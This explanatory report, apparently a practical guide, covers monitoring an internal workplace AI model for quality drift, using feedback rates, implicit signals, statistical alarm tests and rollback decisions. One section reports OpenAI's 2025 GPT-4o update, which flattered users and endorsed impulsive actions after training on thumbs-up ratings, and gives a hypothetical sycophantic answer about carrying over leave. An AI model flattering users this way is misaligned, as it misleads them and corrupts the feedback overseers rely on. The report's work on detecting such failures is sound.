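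The report could have been lost at almost any point. The planner might have believed the answer, or might have been using a phone app with no feedback button. The click might have gone to a dashboard that only the vendor reads. If the planner had complained two months later, Calder might already have deleted the text of the conversation. Even after a correct diagnosis, HR might have left the old file in place because another team still used it.

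These losses multiply. The earlier example had 12 wrong leave answers a month. If half the recipients notice the error, a fifth of those report it, four fifths of the reports reach somebody who can open the log, and half of those lead to the right diagnosis, Calder would diagnose the fault from a complaint about once every two months.

NVIDIA's team traced some complaints to their causes. One employee asked NVInfo how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and NVInfo answered that it didn't have enough information. A routing step, which chooses among seven specialized parts of the assistant, had sent the question to the part for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. Another employee asked about the "RESS planning team". NVInfo rewrote the question before searching and expanded the abbreviation to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". The team could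 find these causes because NVInfo logs the chosen route and the rewritten question with each answer.

Most complaints were harder to use. Of 495 thumbs-down ratings, Shukla and colleagues attributed 26 to routing and an estimated 16 to rewriting, and put the other 453 under "other errors". They based the estimate on a manual review of 250 ratings, a process they found too slow to continue at scale. They also tried an LLM judge, but only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged were actual routing errors. Company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which further limited the analysis.

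### Response rates in three workplace studies

NVIDIA's team collected 1,224 ratings in three months, 729 positive and 495 negative. One passage in the paper counts the 495 negative ratings as 495 employees, but one person may have given several. Dividing 495 by 30,000 gives 1.7%, but this is not a response rate because only about 800 people used NVInfo in a typical week. They asked about 2,000 different questions a week. If that held for all 13 weeks, employees rated about 4.7% of the questions and gave a thumbs-down to 1.9%.

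Google's Auto-Diagnose has a much lower feedback rate. It uses a language model to read the logs of failed integration tests, which check whether several pieces of software work together, and posts a likely cause in the code review system. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports 224,782 runs after the launch in May 2025 and 517 responses, a feedback rate of 0.0023, or one in 435. The median across 370 tools that post in the same system was 0.0012. The mean was 0.1042, so a minority of the tools must get far more feedback than the rest.

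Even the rate of 0.0023 overstates how often people rated Auto-Diagnose. Of the 517 responses, 436 were clicks on "Please fix", a button reviewers use to ask the programmer to act on the diagnosis. The other 81 were ratings from programmers, 51 "Helpful" and 30 "Not helpful", or about one rating for every 2,800 runs.

IBM got more responses by asking at the end of each session. Its support engineers use a tool that picks out suspicious lines from customers' software logs. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 months of use. Engineers could say in an optional survey whether the output was useful, how much time it had saved and what could be better. They responded for 565 customer tickets, or 23.5% of the total, and called the output useful in 46.7% of their responses.

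| Tool | How people could respond | What counted as a response | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVInfo | Buttons under each answer | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Questions | About 4.7% (estimated) |
| Google's Auto-Diagnose | Buttons on a diagnosis that appeared unasked | Ratings and "Please fix" clicks | Automatic runs | 0.23% |
| IBM's log tool | Survey at the end of each session | A completed survey | Customer tickets | 23.5% |

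IBM's rate is about a hundred times Google's, but the two rates aren't a direct comparison of engineers' willingness to give feedback. IBM's engineers had chosen to run the tool and then saw a survey, while Google's programmers received diagnoses they hadn't requested. The rates also depend on the denominator. Auto-Diagnose often ran several times on one code change, and 0.5% of the changes received feedback. IBM's engineers ran their tool 4,227 times on 2,394 tickets, so counting one response per ticket but dividing by runs would give about 13%.

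An employer therefore can't use any of these figures as a target for its own assistant, but it can compare its response rate with its earlier rate, provided nobody has moved the button or changed the survey.

### The bias toward unhappy users

People are more likely to give feedback after a bad experience than after a good one, a tendency all three workplace studies describe. NVInfo could fit this pattern even though 60% of its ratings were positive. If 10% of its roughly 26,000 answers were bad, and every thumbs-down went to a bad answer, then employees rated 19% of the bad answers and only 3% of the good ones.

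The share of negative ratings can change even when the assistant's answers stay the same. Shukla and colleagues recommend asking "Was this answer helpful?" to collect more positive feedback. If such a prompt tripled the number of thumbs-up ratings for NVInfo without changing the number of thumbs-down ratings, the negative share would fall from 40% to 18%. Someone who didn't know about the prompt could conclude that the assistant had improved.

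A company should also be careful about dismissing bad ratings as bias. Three experts at Google judged that Auto-Diagnose had found the right cause in 64 of 71 test failures, or 90%, but only 63% of programmers' ratings were "Helpful". Ziftci and colleagues suggest that negativity bias contributed to this gap. It probably did, but a correct diagnosis can also be unhelpful. One programmer told them the tool should supply the fix instead of a summary.

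Gupta and colleagues likewise cite negativity bias to explain why just over half of IBM's responses were unfavorable. But when they interviewed engineers and examined the logs behind some of the complaints, they also found real problems. The tool was slow on some very large collections of logs and sometimes crashed. It worked poorly on hardware logs, which differ from the software logs used to train its models. Some experts could find the fault just as fast by hand. IBM would have missed these problems if it had only adjusted the ratings for bias.

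Engineers gave no answer for more than three quarters of the tickets, so the survey provides little evidence of how useful the tool was overall. The tool could have helped with anywhere from 11% of tickets, if all the missing responses would have been unfavorable, to 87%, if all would have been favorable.

### How long it takes for extra reports to stand out

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and gets 20 reports on a normal day. A defect then spoils 100 answers a day, and five of the people affected report it. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of its average, or about 4.5, so five extra reports in one day could easily be chance.

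Over several days, the excess grows faster than the noise. With r routine reports and e extra reports a day, the expected excess after d days is e · d and the standard deviation is √(r · d). The excess reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for an alarm, when

d = 9r ÷ e².

For r = 20 and e = 5, this gives 7.2 days. An assistant that gives 500 answers a day, with the same rates, gets one routine report a day and one extra report every four days, so the formula gives 9 × 1 ÷ 0.25², or 144 days.

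| Answers a day | Routine reports a day | Extra reports a day | Days to three standard deviations | Spoiled answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 5 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.25 | 144 | 720 |

Both assistants give the same number of extra bad answers before the excess is noticeable, but the smaller one takes 20 times as long. Ask Calder, with 6,000 questions a month, would need a year. The formula also underestimates the time needed, because it assumes that the company knows its normal rate exactly. A company that estimates the rate from an earlier period of the same length needs twice as long. Even then, the count has only about a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold. Reports also often come in bursts after somebody mentions a problem in a chat channel.

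A small company should have someone read every report and open the log entry behind it, rather than wait for the total to rise. The smaller assistant would get only 180 reports in 144 days, so one person could check them all. About 36 would come from the defect, and any one of them might be enough to find the cause.

Sorting reports by subject also helps. Suppose the defect affects only questions about parental leave, which normally produce one complaint in 50 days. The company can expect the defect to cause three such complaints in its first 12 days. Without a defect, the chance of at least three in 12 days is about 0.2%. But if the company watches 50 subjects like this, there is a 9% chance that at least one will produce three or more complaints by luck in any 12-day period. Three complaints about one subject are therefore a good reason to read the logs, but they don't prove that something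 is broken.

### Rephrasing, abandonment and edits

Implicit feedback is any sign of satisfaction or trouble that a company infers from what users do. Its main advantage is covering people who never click a feedback button. In addition to ratings, NVIDIA's team watched for repeated questions and abandoned sessions, though it didn't consider these signs a substitute for direct feedback.

**Rephrasing** is the easiest sign to interpret. If the planner asks about parental leave and a minute later asks, "Parental leave allowance 2026, not 2025", the first answer probably failed. Software can count such pairs with an embedding model that finds similar questions asked within a few minutes of each other. It will also count some ordinary follow-ups, such as "And for adoption?", and switching to a new embedding model may change which pairs it counts.

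Employees rephrase questions much more often than they file reports, but the routine level of rephrasing is also higher. Suppose that users of the smaller assistant in the table rephrase 12% of their questions, or 60 a day, and that half the people who get one of the five spoiled answers each day rephrase too. The 2.5 extra rephrasings a day would take about 86 days to reach three standard deviations. That is faster than the 144 days it would take with reports, but still nearly three months.

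**Abandonment** means that a user stops before finishing a task. It is hard to recognize after a simple question, because someone who closes the window after one answer may have learned everything they needed. Longer tasks give clearer evidence. If an employee spends ten minutes drafting a letter with the assistant and leaves without copying any of it, the draft was probably no good.

Edits show how much of a draft or piece of code the user kept, but the size of an edit may not reflect how serious the problem was. An HR clerk who replaces "sixteen" with "eighteen" in a 120-word letter has corrected a serious error by changing less than 1% of the text. Another clerk who rewrites half the letter may only dislike its tone. If a clerk sends the letter without reading it, the lack of edits looks like satisfaction.

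### Claude Code's frustration measure

Anthropic uses a cruder signal in Claude Code, which searches users' messages for swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Developers found the search in about 512,000 lines of the product's code that the company accidentally published on March 31, 2026. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the software appears to log that the user was negative when it finds a match, but this doesn't change the model's answer. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the code, described it as a product health metric that shows whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next.

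Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic puts the results on a dashboard and uses them as one sign of whether people are having a good experience. The article also quotes the developer Rahat Chowdhury, who found a fuller classification of moods that applies only to Anthropic's employees. When an employee seems frustrated, the software asks them to share the transcript, which gives engineers a specific report to investigate.

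The search uses fixed text patterns, which cost almost nothing to run, while having a language model read every message would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. A fixed list is also useful for monitoring because it doesn't change when a provider updates a model, as an LLM judge might. If the share of matching messages doubles after a release, the increase can't be due to a change in the list.

The rate also depends on who is using the tool. A programmer may write "this sucks" about their own code, and a polite one may put up with ten bad answers without swearing. If a company gives the tool to a department that swears more, the rate will rise even if the tool works just as well. The list also needs a version for every language that employees use. Neither article gives figures from Anthropic's dashboard, so it is unclear whether the rate rose during Claude Code's decline that spring.

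At Calder, the measure would probably find very little. Employees who know their employer keeps their messages are likely to be careful about what they type, and many send only one short question. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Scientific American that how a company uses such a signal is a separate question from how simple it is. At Calder, a count of each employee's angry messages could end up in an appraisal.

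### What a usage quota does to the figures

Usage is a poor sign of quality when the employer requires it, because employees can't freely stop using a tool that doesn't help them, as people otherwise tend to do. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal assistant to its non-production staff in March 2025. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then told about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan for repeated ones.

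By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But among employees who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each of the last working days of the month had more than twice the activity of a day in the first half. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% either repeated one of the employee's own earlier queries word for word or had nothing to do with work. A language model labeled the queries by relevance, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

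Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. Gong and colleagues think this can't explain the pattern, because repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the company lowered the quota, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

The company cut the quota to 100 in July, but its branches applied the change at different times. In December, 15 still enforced the old quota, so the researchers could compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop, and the change in other queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, though that estimate comes from only eight branches.

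An analyst who saw only the number of queries would have mistaken the April rise for enthusiasm and the later 30% fall for a loss of trust in the assistant. The analyst could also have missed a real decline in quality, because employees had to submit 200 queries however bad the answers were.

The quota would also distort implicit feedback. Software that treats a repeated question as a sign of trouble would raise false alarms at the end of every month, when employees repeat questions to meet the quota. A company with a quota should at least exclude exact repeats and compare the same days of different months. Use beyond the quota is also more informative than use up to it. Under the lower quota, 25% of active employees exceeded the requirement by more than 10%, compared with 5% under the higher one.

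### The update to GPT-4o that users rated highly

Users can also prefer a worse assistant. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

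User ratings contributed to sycophancy in a ChatGPT update. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score highly on one or more reward signals. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Ratings also helped the update get through testing. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But its A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, were positive, and OpenAI released the update. Users then complained publicly that the model was fawning. A user may enjoy each flattering answer enough to click thumbs-up and only later find the pattern tiresome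 or harmful. This fits OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The same thing could happen with an internal assistant. A planner might ask, "I can carry all my unused leave into next year, can't I?" The old model gives the correct limit of five days. A more sycophantic one answers yes, and the planner clicks thumbs-up and doesn't discover the mistake until January. If many employees ask leading questions like this, Ask Calder's ratings will rise as its answers get worse.

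Calder could guard against this by including leading questions in its canary set and checking a sample of highly rated answers against the documents. It could also ask some employees again a few weeks later whether the answer turned out to be right. Testers' vague unease is also worth taking seriously, since in the OpenAI episode it was a better guide than the ratings.

### Why employees say nothing

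An employee may recognize a bad answer and still not report it. Rao and colleagues cite research that found people may stay silent because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can. A visible button solves both problems, but employees still have other reasons not to report.

Some employees blame themselves for poor answers. Someone who has taken a course on writing prompts may assume they asked the question badly and rephrase it until something works. Others don't want anyone to know they used the assistant. A depot manager who uses Ask Calder to write the weekly safety summary may hesitate to send IT a report with the whole conversation attached.

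A workaround also removes the reason to complain. The payroll clerk whose spreadsheet import failed because of an extra sentence can delete that sentence every week, which is quicker than writing a ticket. At the medical-device company, employees met an unwelcome quota partly with repeated and irrelevant queries, and their objections took three months to reach the chief executive's office through the branches. The office then lowered the quota without looking at what employees had typed, so it learned that the quota was a burden but not that employees were padding their query counts.

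Employees who switch to a personal account on a public chatbot are the hardest to learn from. They leave no rephrased questions or edits in the company's logs, and the assistant's average rating may rise once its least satisfied users leave. A fall in the number of regular users is sometimes the only sign that they have switched.

These explanations are plausible, but studies of feedback buttons can't show how common each one is, because users who stay silent don't say why. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that the programmers they interviewed had all given feedback, and that others might think differently.

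An employer can estimate how many problems go unreported by surveying employees. Calder could pick 100 recent conversations at random and ask the employee in each one, within a day or two, whether the answer was good enough and, if not, whether they told anyone. Suppose 15 had a problem and two reported it. The best estimate is that one problem in seven or eight gets reported, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 2% to 40%. Calder would have to repeat the survey for several months to get a useful figure. But even in the first survey, the 13 who told no one could explain why, and some would probably describe faults IT didn't know about.

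## Telling slow drift from noise and finding its cause

Calder can now plot several numbers week by week, such as its canary score, the results of its endpoint tests and the share of questions that employees rephrase. All of them fluctuate by chance, so Calder needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general method, which is to choose a score, estimate how it behaves while the assistant is working normally, and raise an alarm when later scores persistently depart from that.

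### Fixed and rolling baselines

The obvious rule is to compare this week's score with the average of the last four weeks. That average is a rolling baseline because it changes as new measurements arrive. A fixed baseline keeps the value it had when someone last checked that the assistant worked.

A rolling baseline doesn't catch slow drift. In the table, Ask Calder's canary score starts at 90 and falls half a point a week, with no noise. Calder raises an alarm if the score is more than 3 points below the baseline. The last column shows the cumulative sum test, explained below.

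| Week | Score | Below the mean of the previous four weeks | Below the fixed baseline of 90 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 89.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 87.0 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 7.5 (alarm) |
| 7 | 86.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 (alarm) | 10.5 |

The rolling baseline falls as fast as the score, so the gap between them stays at 1.25 points even after a year, when the score would be 64. The fixed baseline raises an alarm in week 7.

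Lowering the rolling threshold to 1 point would catch this drift but also cause many false alarms. If chance typically moves the weekly score by one point, an unchanged assistant would cross that threshold in nearly one week in five.

Fixed baselines have the opposite weakness. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of AI agents that learned from each other. Alarm limits based on a fixed early period kept triggering alarms as the agents learned, even though the learning was intended. Limits based on a rolling window triggered few alarms, but when one agent gradually started giving bad answers, the limits adjusted to those answers and largely missed the change. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. Calder can use a rolling baseline to spot sudden jumps and a fixed one to spot slow drift, as long as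 somebody decides when the fixed one is out of date.

### The cumulative sum test

A fixed baseline with a 3-point threshold uses only the latest score. Five weeks in a row at 2 points below the baseline would be strong evidence of a decline, but none of them would raise an alarm. The cumulative sum test adds up the shortfalls:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + baseline − score − k),

with an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k is a small shortfall that the test forgives each week. Taking the maximum with zero stops good weeks from building up credit that would hide a later decline.

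In the table, the allowance k is 0.5 and the limit h is 5. The shortfall in week 1 equals the allowance, so S stays at zero. S then grows by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points, reaches 5.0 in week 5 and passes the limit in week 6.

Real scores are noisy. If Calder asks 100 canary questions five times each, with the variation assumed earlier, the weekly score has a standard deviation of about one point. The cumulative sum alarm would then almost always come between week 4 and week 7. The 3-point rule would typically catch the same drift in week 6, only about a week later than the cumulative sum, because the shortfall keeps growing until it triggers any rule with a fixed baseline.

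The cumulative sum has a bigger advantage when a score drops a little and stays there. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), and factories have long used it to detect small shifts in production. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. It compares the cumulative sum with a rule that raises an alarm whenever one reading is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, with both methods set to detect rises as well as falls.

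| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Average readings until an alarm, single-reading rule | Average readings until an alarm, cumulative sum (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly rounds, the single-reading rule would take about ten months to detect a lasting one-point drop, and the cumulative sum would take about ten weeks. The single-reading rule is slightly faster at detecting a sudden large drop, so people often run both, according to the chapter.

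These figures assume that Calder knows its baseline exactly. If it averages only four healthy weeks, the average will be at least half a point too high about one time in six. The test can't distinguish that error from a real half-point drop, and would raise a false alarm after 38 readings on average. Calder could run a round every working day for the first five weeks after launch, which would reduce the typical error to 0.2 points.

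It also has to choose k and h from its own data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set the limits of a cumulative sum test on one model, GPT-4o-mini, and applied them unchanged to two others. The test caught the deliberate drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one and in 1 of 18 with the other.

The last week in which the running sum S was zero is also a rough estimate of when the decline began, so engineers can start searching the change log at that week. After a repair, they can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero to detect the problem sooner if the repair didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average time to detect a drop of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, and shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430.

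### False alarms and repeated checks

If Calder tracks 20 measures and tests each one every day at the 5% level, it will get one false alarm a day on average even if nothing changes. If some measures are related, as answer length and the refusal rate may be, the average is still one a day but the alarms come in bunches. Engineers who investigate these alarms for a few weeks will probably start ignoring them. Twenty cumulative sum tests with the settings above would give a false alarm about every 23 days.

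Checking one measure repeatedly causes the same problem. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate if the company decides in advance how many answers to collect and tests them once. If it tests repeatedly as answers arrive and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests, the rate is about 19%, and with unlimited tests it approaches 100%.

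*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common monitoring rule on streams of grades from an LLM judge. After every new grade, the rule compares a rolling window of recent grades with the baseline, using a 5% significance test each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, it raised an alarm before the change happened.

E-values repair this by treating evidence as winnings in a bet. Calder starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that give it no expected profit if the claim is true. Suppose canary answers normally fail 10% of the time. Calder doubles its stake whenever an answer fails and multiplies it by 8/9 whenever one passes. While the failure rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is

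0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

If the failure rate rises to 20%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 answers. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains why 20 is a suitable threshold. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, 1/α is 20, so Calder can check after every answer and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In Li's experiment, a test of this kind raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams.

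The guarantee makes detection slower after a long healthy period, because the stake shrinks during that time. After 1,000 normal answers, it would typically be so small that a rise in failures to 20% would take roughly another 900 answers to detect. *E-detectors* (2022) deals with this by starting a new bet at every reading and combining the evidence, which is similar to the floor at zero in the cumulative sum. The guarantee then becomes a limit on how often false alarms occur on average.

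Both methods can still give too many false alarms if one bad reading makes the next more likely. Xie warns that an assistant's successive interactions are rarely independent, because users react to earlier answers and many answers depend on the same documents. Calder should therefore test its rule on several months of past scores from when the assistant was working normally before relying on it.

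### Averages that hide a failing group

If depot staff send a fifth of the questions and their success rate falls by 10 points, the company-wide rate falls by only 2. A separate chart for depot staff would show the full 10-point drop, which is five times as large. The chart would use a fifth as many answers, but this would increase the noise by a factor of only √5, or about 2.2. It would therefore provide equally strong evidence of the drop in about a fifth of the time.

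Li found this effect in a simulation where quality fell on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when it sent 30% of the answers to the more reliable of two judges. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the decline with the same number of checks.

Each chart adds false alarms, so Calder can't chart every combination of department, subject and phone model. It should choose in advance a few groups where a failure would be serious or easy to miss, such as drivers and injury reports. If it searches the data for the worst-looking group after a complaint, it will nearly always find one that seems to be doing badly, so it should confirm the decline on new answers.

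### When to replace a fixed baseline

Calder should replace its baseline after a deliberate change that somebody has checked and accepted, such as a new model, and whenever the questions or the grading method change. It shouldn't replace the baseline just because of a low score. If engineers lower the baseline because the old one keeps raising alarms, they are manually creating a rolling baseline.

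When the test questions change, the evidence collected so far applies only to the old set. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) recommends freezing the new set and restarting the bet at 1. The cumulative sum should also restart.

Calder should keep the launch baseline even after it adopts a newer one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, point out that small losses can add up even when each is tolerable. Five updates that each lower the assistant's score by 2 points would leave it 10 points below its launch score, even though each update passed a 3-point limit relative to the previous version.

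### Check the measuring instrument first

An alarm is only useful if somebody knows what to do next. A participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". One person's remark doesn't show how many organizations lack a plan, but it fits other complaints raised in the workshops about missing baselines and thresholds.

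The quickest step is to check whether the measurement has changed rather than the assistant. The LLM judge can regrade Calder's set of human-graded answers within minutes, and an engineer should also check that the test account still works and that nobody has renamed a log field.

Li tested how well such regrading can tell a changed judge from a worse product. The judge regraded one of 200 human-graded answers after every five new ones. When Li swapped the judge for a slightly more lenient model, the regrading detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 human-graded answers and one regrade in every 20, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

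Sparse regrading can also lead a company to blame the wrong component. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher and left the product unchanged. With the smaller set and slower schedule, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling grades triggered the product alarm before the judge check had enough data. Calder can avoid this by regrading the whole set as soon as an alarm goes off, before anyone rolls back the assistant.

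### Replaying requests and restoring components

If the judge hasn't changed, engineers can replay perhaps 50 stored requests from before the decline. They send each one several times, with the instructions, passages and tool results exactly as the model first received them, straight to the endpoint that Ask Calder uses now. The same judge then grades the old and new answers together. If the new answers are clearly worse, the provider's model or the software that runs it has probably changed. If they are as good as the old ones, the engineers can look at the harness and documents.

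The replay should reuse the recorded tool results rather than call the tools again, partly because some tools send emails or alter records. If Calder has deleted the text of employees' conversations, it can replay canary requests instead.

Engineers can make a second comparison using a pinned version. If Ask Calder uses an alias and the provider still offers the model the alias pointed to at launch, they can send the same requests to both. If the old model still gives good answers and the alias gives bad ones, the new model is the likely cause. If the old model also does worse than it did at launch, the provider may have changed the software that serves both.

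Engineers find a fault in the harness by restoring one component at a time and measuring how much of the lost performance each one recovers. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether individual steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. When retrieved examples replaced the earlier steps of the same problem, its accuracy fell 21.6 points, from 76.6% to 55.0%. Putting the earlier steps back raised it to 69.9%, so the missing context accounted for 14.9 points. *LUCID* attributes the other 6.7 points to the distracting examples.

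This arithmetic can mislead when two changes interact. Suppose Calder's provider switches the model in the same month that the vendor rewrites the system prompt:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 89% |
| New model | 88% | 80% |

Suppose a score falls by 10 points after both the prompt and the model change. Restoring the old prompt recovers 8 points, and restoring the old model instead recovers 9. The new model alone therefore lowers the score by only 2 points and the new prompt alone by 1, so most of the drop comes from combining them. Engineers who tested only the new prompt on the old model would have approved it. Anthropic describes a similar case in Claude Code, where a length limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every combination of old and new versions of four components takes 16 rounds, so it makes sense to restore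 each component separately and then test only the pairs that look suspicious.

Replay is less reliable for an assistant that searches several times before answering, because each search depends on what the previous one found. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors at known steps of such searches, let the assistant continue, and tested whether different methods could find the faulty step. For errors planted in the second search, repairing one step and leaving the others unchanged identified the right step in 59% of 51 failures. An LLM judge that read the record identified it in 49%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

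A third method, which repaired a step and then reran everything after it, was right only 14% of the time. It started with the earliest step, and rerunning from there would often have replaced the faulty second search too, so the method probably attributed errors in the second step to the first. Pothuru and colleagues also gave all these methods the correct final answer, which an engineer may not have. For a long task, Calder should treat a replay's result as a lead and check it by reading the full record.

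### Reading the signals together

No single test identifies the cause, but the results usually form a pattern:

| Likely source | Stored requests sent straight to the model | Canary questions through the assistant | Passages found for the same question | Employees' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | Worse | Worse | Same | Worse |
| System prompt or settings | Same | Worse | Same | Worse |
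| Documents or search index | Same | Worse on some subjects | Different | Worse on some subjects |
| Policy changed but document didn't | Same | Wrong on that subject, if Calder updated the expected answer | Same | Wrong on that subject |
| Users | Same | Same | Same | Worse overall, unchanged for similar questions |
| LLM judge | Same when a person grades | Seems worse | Same | Seems worse |

In Calder's parental leave case, the stored requests get the same answers as before, the canary score falls only on leave questions, and the search now returns the 2025 handbook. This suggests that the problem is in the documents. If the retrieved passages had changed on every subject, a new embedding model or a rebuilt index would be a more likely cause than one misplaced file.

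Two faults at once produce a mixture of patterns, as the overlapping faults in Claude Code did, and a fault that affects 1% of requests may leave every cell looking normal. The change log can narrow the search, but timing alone is weak evidence. If the vendor, IT and HR together make three changes a week, almost any alarm will come shortly after one of them. Restoring the suspected component and seeing the score recover is much better evidence.

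### Rolling back, warning users or accepting the change

Calder can sometimes act before it knows the cause. If the assistant starts giving wrong advice about reporting injuries, IT can stop it from answering questions on that subject and send people to the safety team while engineers investigate. Xie lists suspending a feature as one possible response, along with recalibration, audits, human review and falling back to another system.

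Rolling back is the best choice when the old version is still available and did the job better. Engineers can easily restore an old system prompt, and they can return to a pinned model until the provider retires it, but they can't reverse changes on the provider's own servers. The old version may have faults that the new one fixed, so engineers should run the canary queries on it before switching. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a related point about medical systems, where disabling a component may remove a safeguard, so the fallback needs checking beforehand. If Calder rolls back to a system prompt from before the privacy rules, the assistant might answer leave questions correctly again but start disclosing colleagues' sick leave.

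A warning is useful when a repair will take days and the fault affects a known subject. To help the planner, Calder could add a line above leave answers saying that some of them quote last year's allowance. A general notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help. Calder should also contact people who have already received a wrong answer. If the company's privacy rules allow it, HR could use the log to find conversations that cited the old handbook and correct those employees' figures before they book their leave.

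Accepting a change needs more evidence than companies often ask for. An engineer may compare a new model with the old one, find no significant decline and approve it. But a small, noisy test rarely finds a significant decline, so the less evidence Calder collects, the easier approval becomes. If D is the measured change in the score, σ its standard error, ε the largest loss Calder will tolerate and z about 1.64, this rule accepts the new model when

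D + zσ ≥ −ε.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the stricter condition

D − zσ ≥ −ε,

which requires good evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. They give the example of a model that is really 20 points worse, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The lenient rule accepts it 56% of the time, and the strict rule less than 0.1% of the time.

The difference grows when a company checks many groups. In one simulation, one of 32 groups had lost slightly more than the tolerance. The usual correction for multiple tests raised the evidence needed to show harm in each group, so the lenient rule approved the harmful model in 99.7% of trials. The strict rule, which required every group to pass, approved it in 2.6%.

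Few employers could meet the strict standard. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure on real data, using small models that recognize handwritten digits. It rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy, because there were only about 36 test examples per digit. Calder would need about 340 questions to show, for a single group, that a new model is no more than 3 points worse, assuming that the new model is equally good and that 5% of answers flip between right and wrong. Calder's 100 canary questions are too few to meet the standard, but it can keep the old model while the provider still offers it. Once the provider sets a retirement date, Calder has to change models based on weaker evidence. It could move one department first while someone in HR reads the new model's answers.

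## Who has reason to look, and what the law requires

Somebody at Calder has to decide that these checks are worth the time. There is an argument that companies will usually do too few of them:

1. The team that runs an internal assistant pays for monitoring it.
2. The benefits go mostly to employees in other departments, each of whom gains a little.
3. A fault that monitoring uncovers reflects badly on the team.
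4. Nobody outside the company will find the fault if the team doesn't look.
5. The team will therefore monitor less than the company would want if it could see all the costs and benefits.

Some invented figures illustrate the first two premises. Suppose monitoring Ask Calder takes half a day of an engineer's time each week, which costs £10,000 a year, and prevents wrong answers to three in every hundred questions, or 2,160 of the 72,000 asked each year. If each wrong answer would have wasted 20 minutes of an employee's time, worth £8, Calder saves £17,280. But if only one wrong answer in 20 leads to a help-desk ticket, and a ticket costs IT £15, IT saves £1,620. After the cost of monitoring, Calder as a whole gains about £7,300, but the IT budget loses about £8,400.

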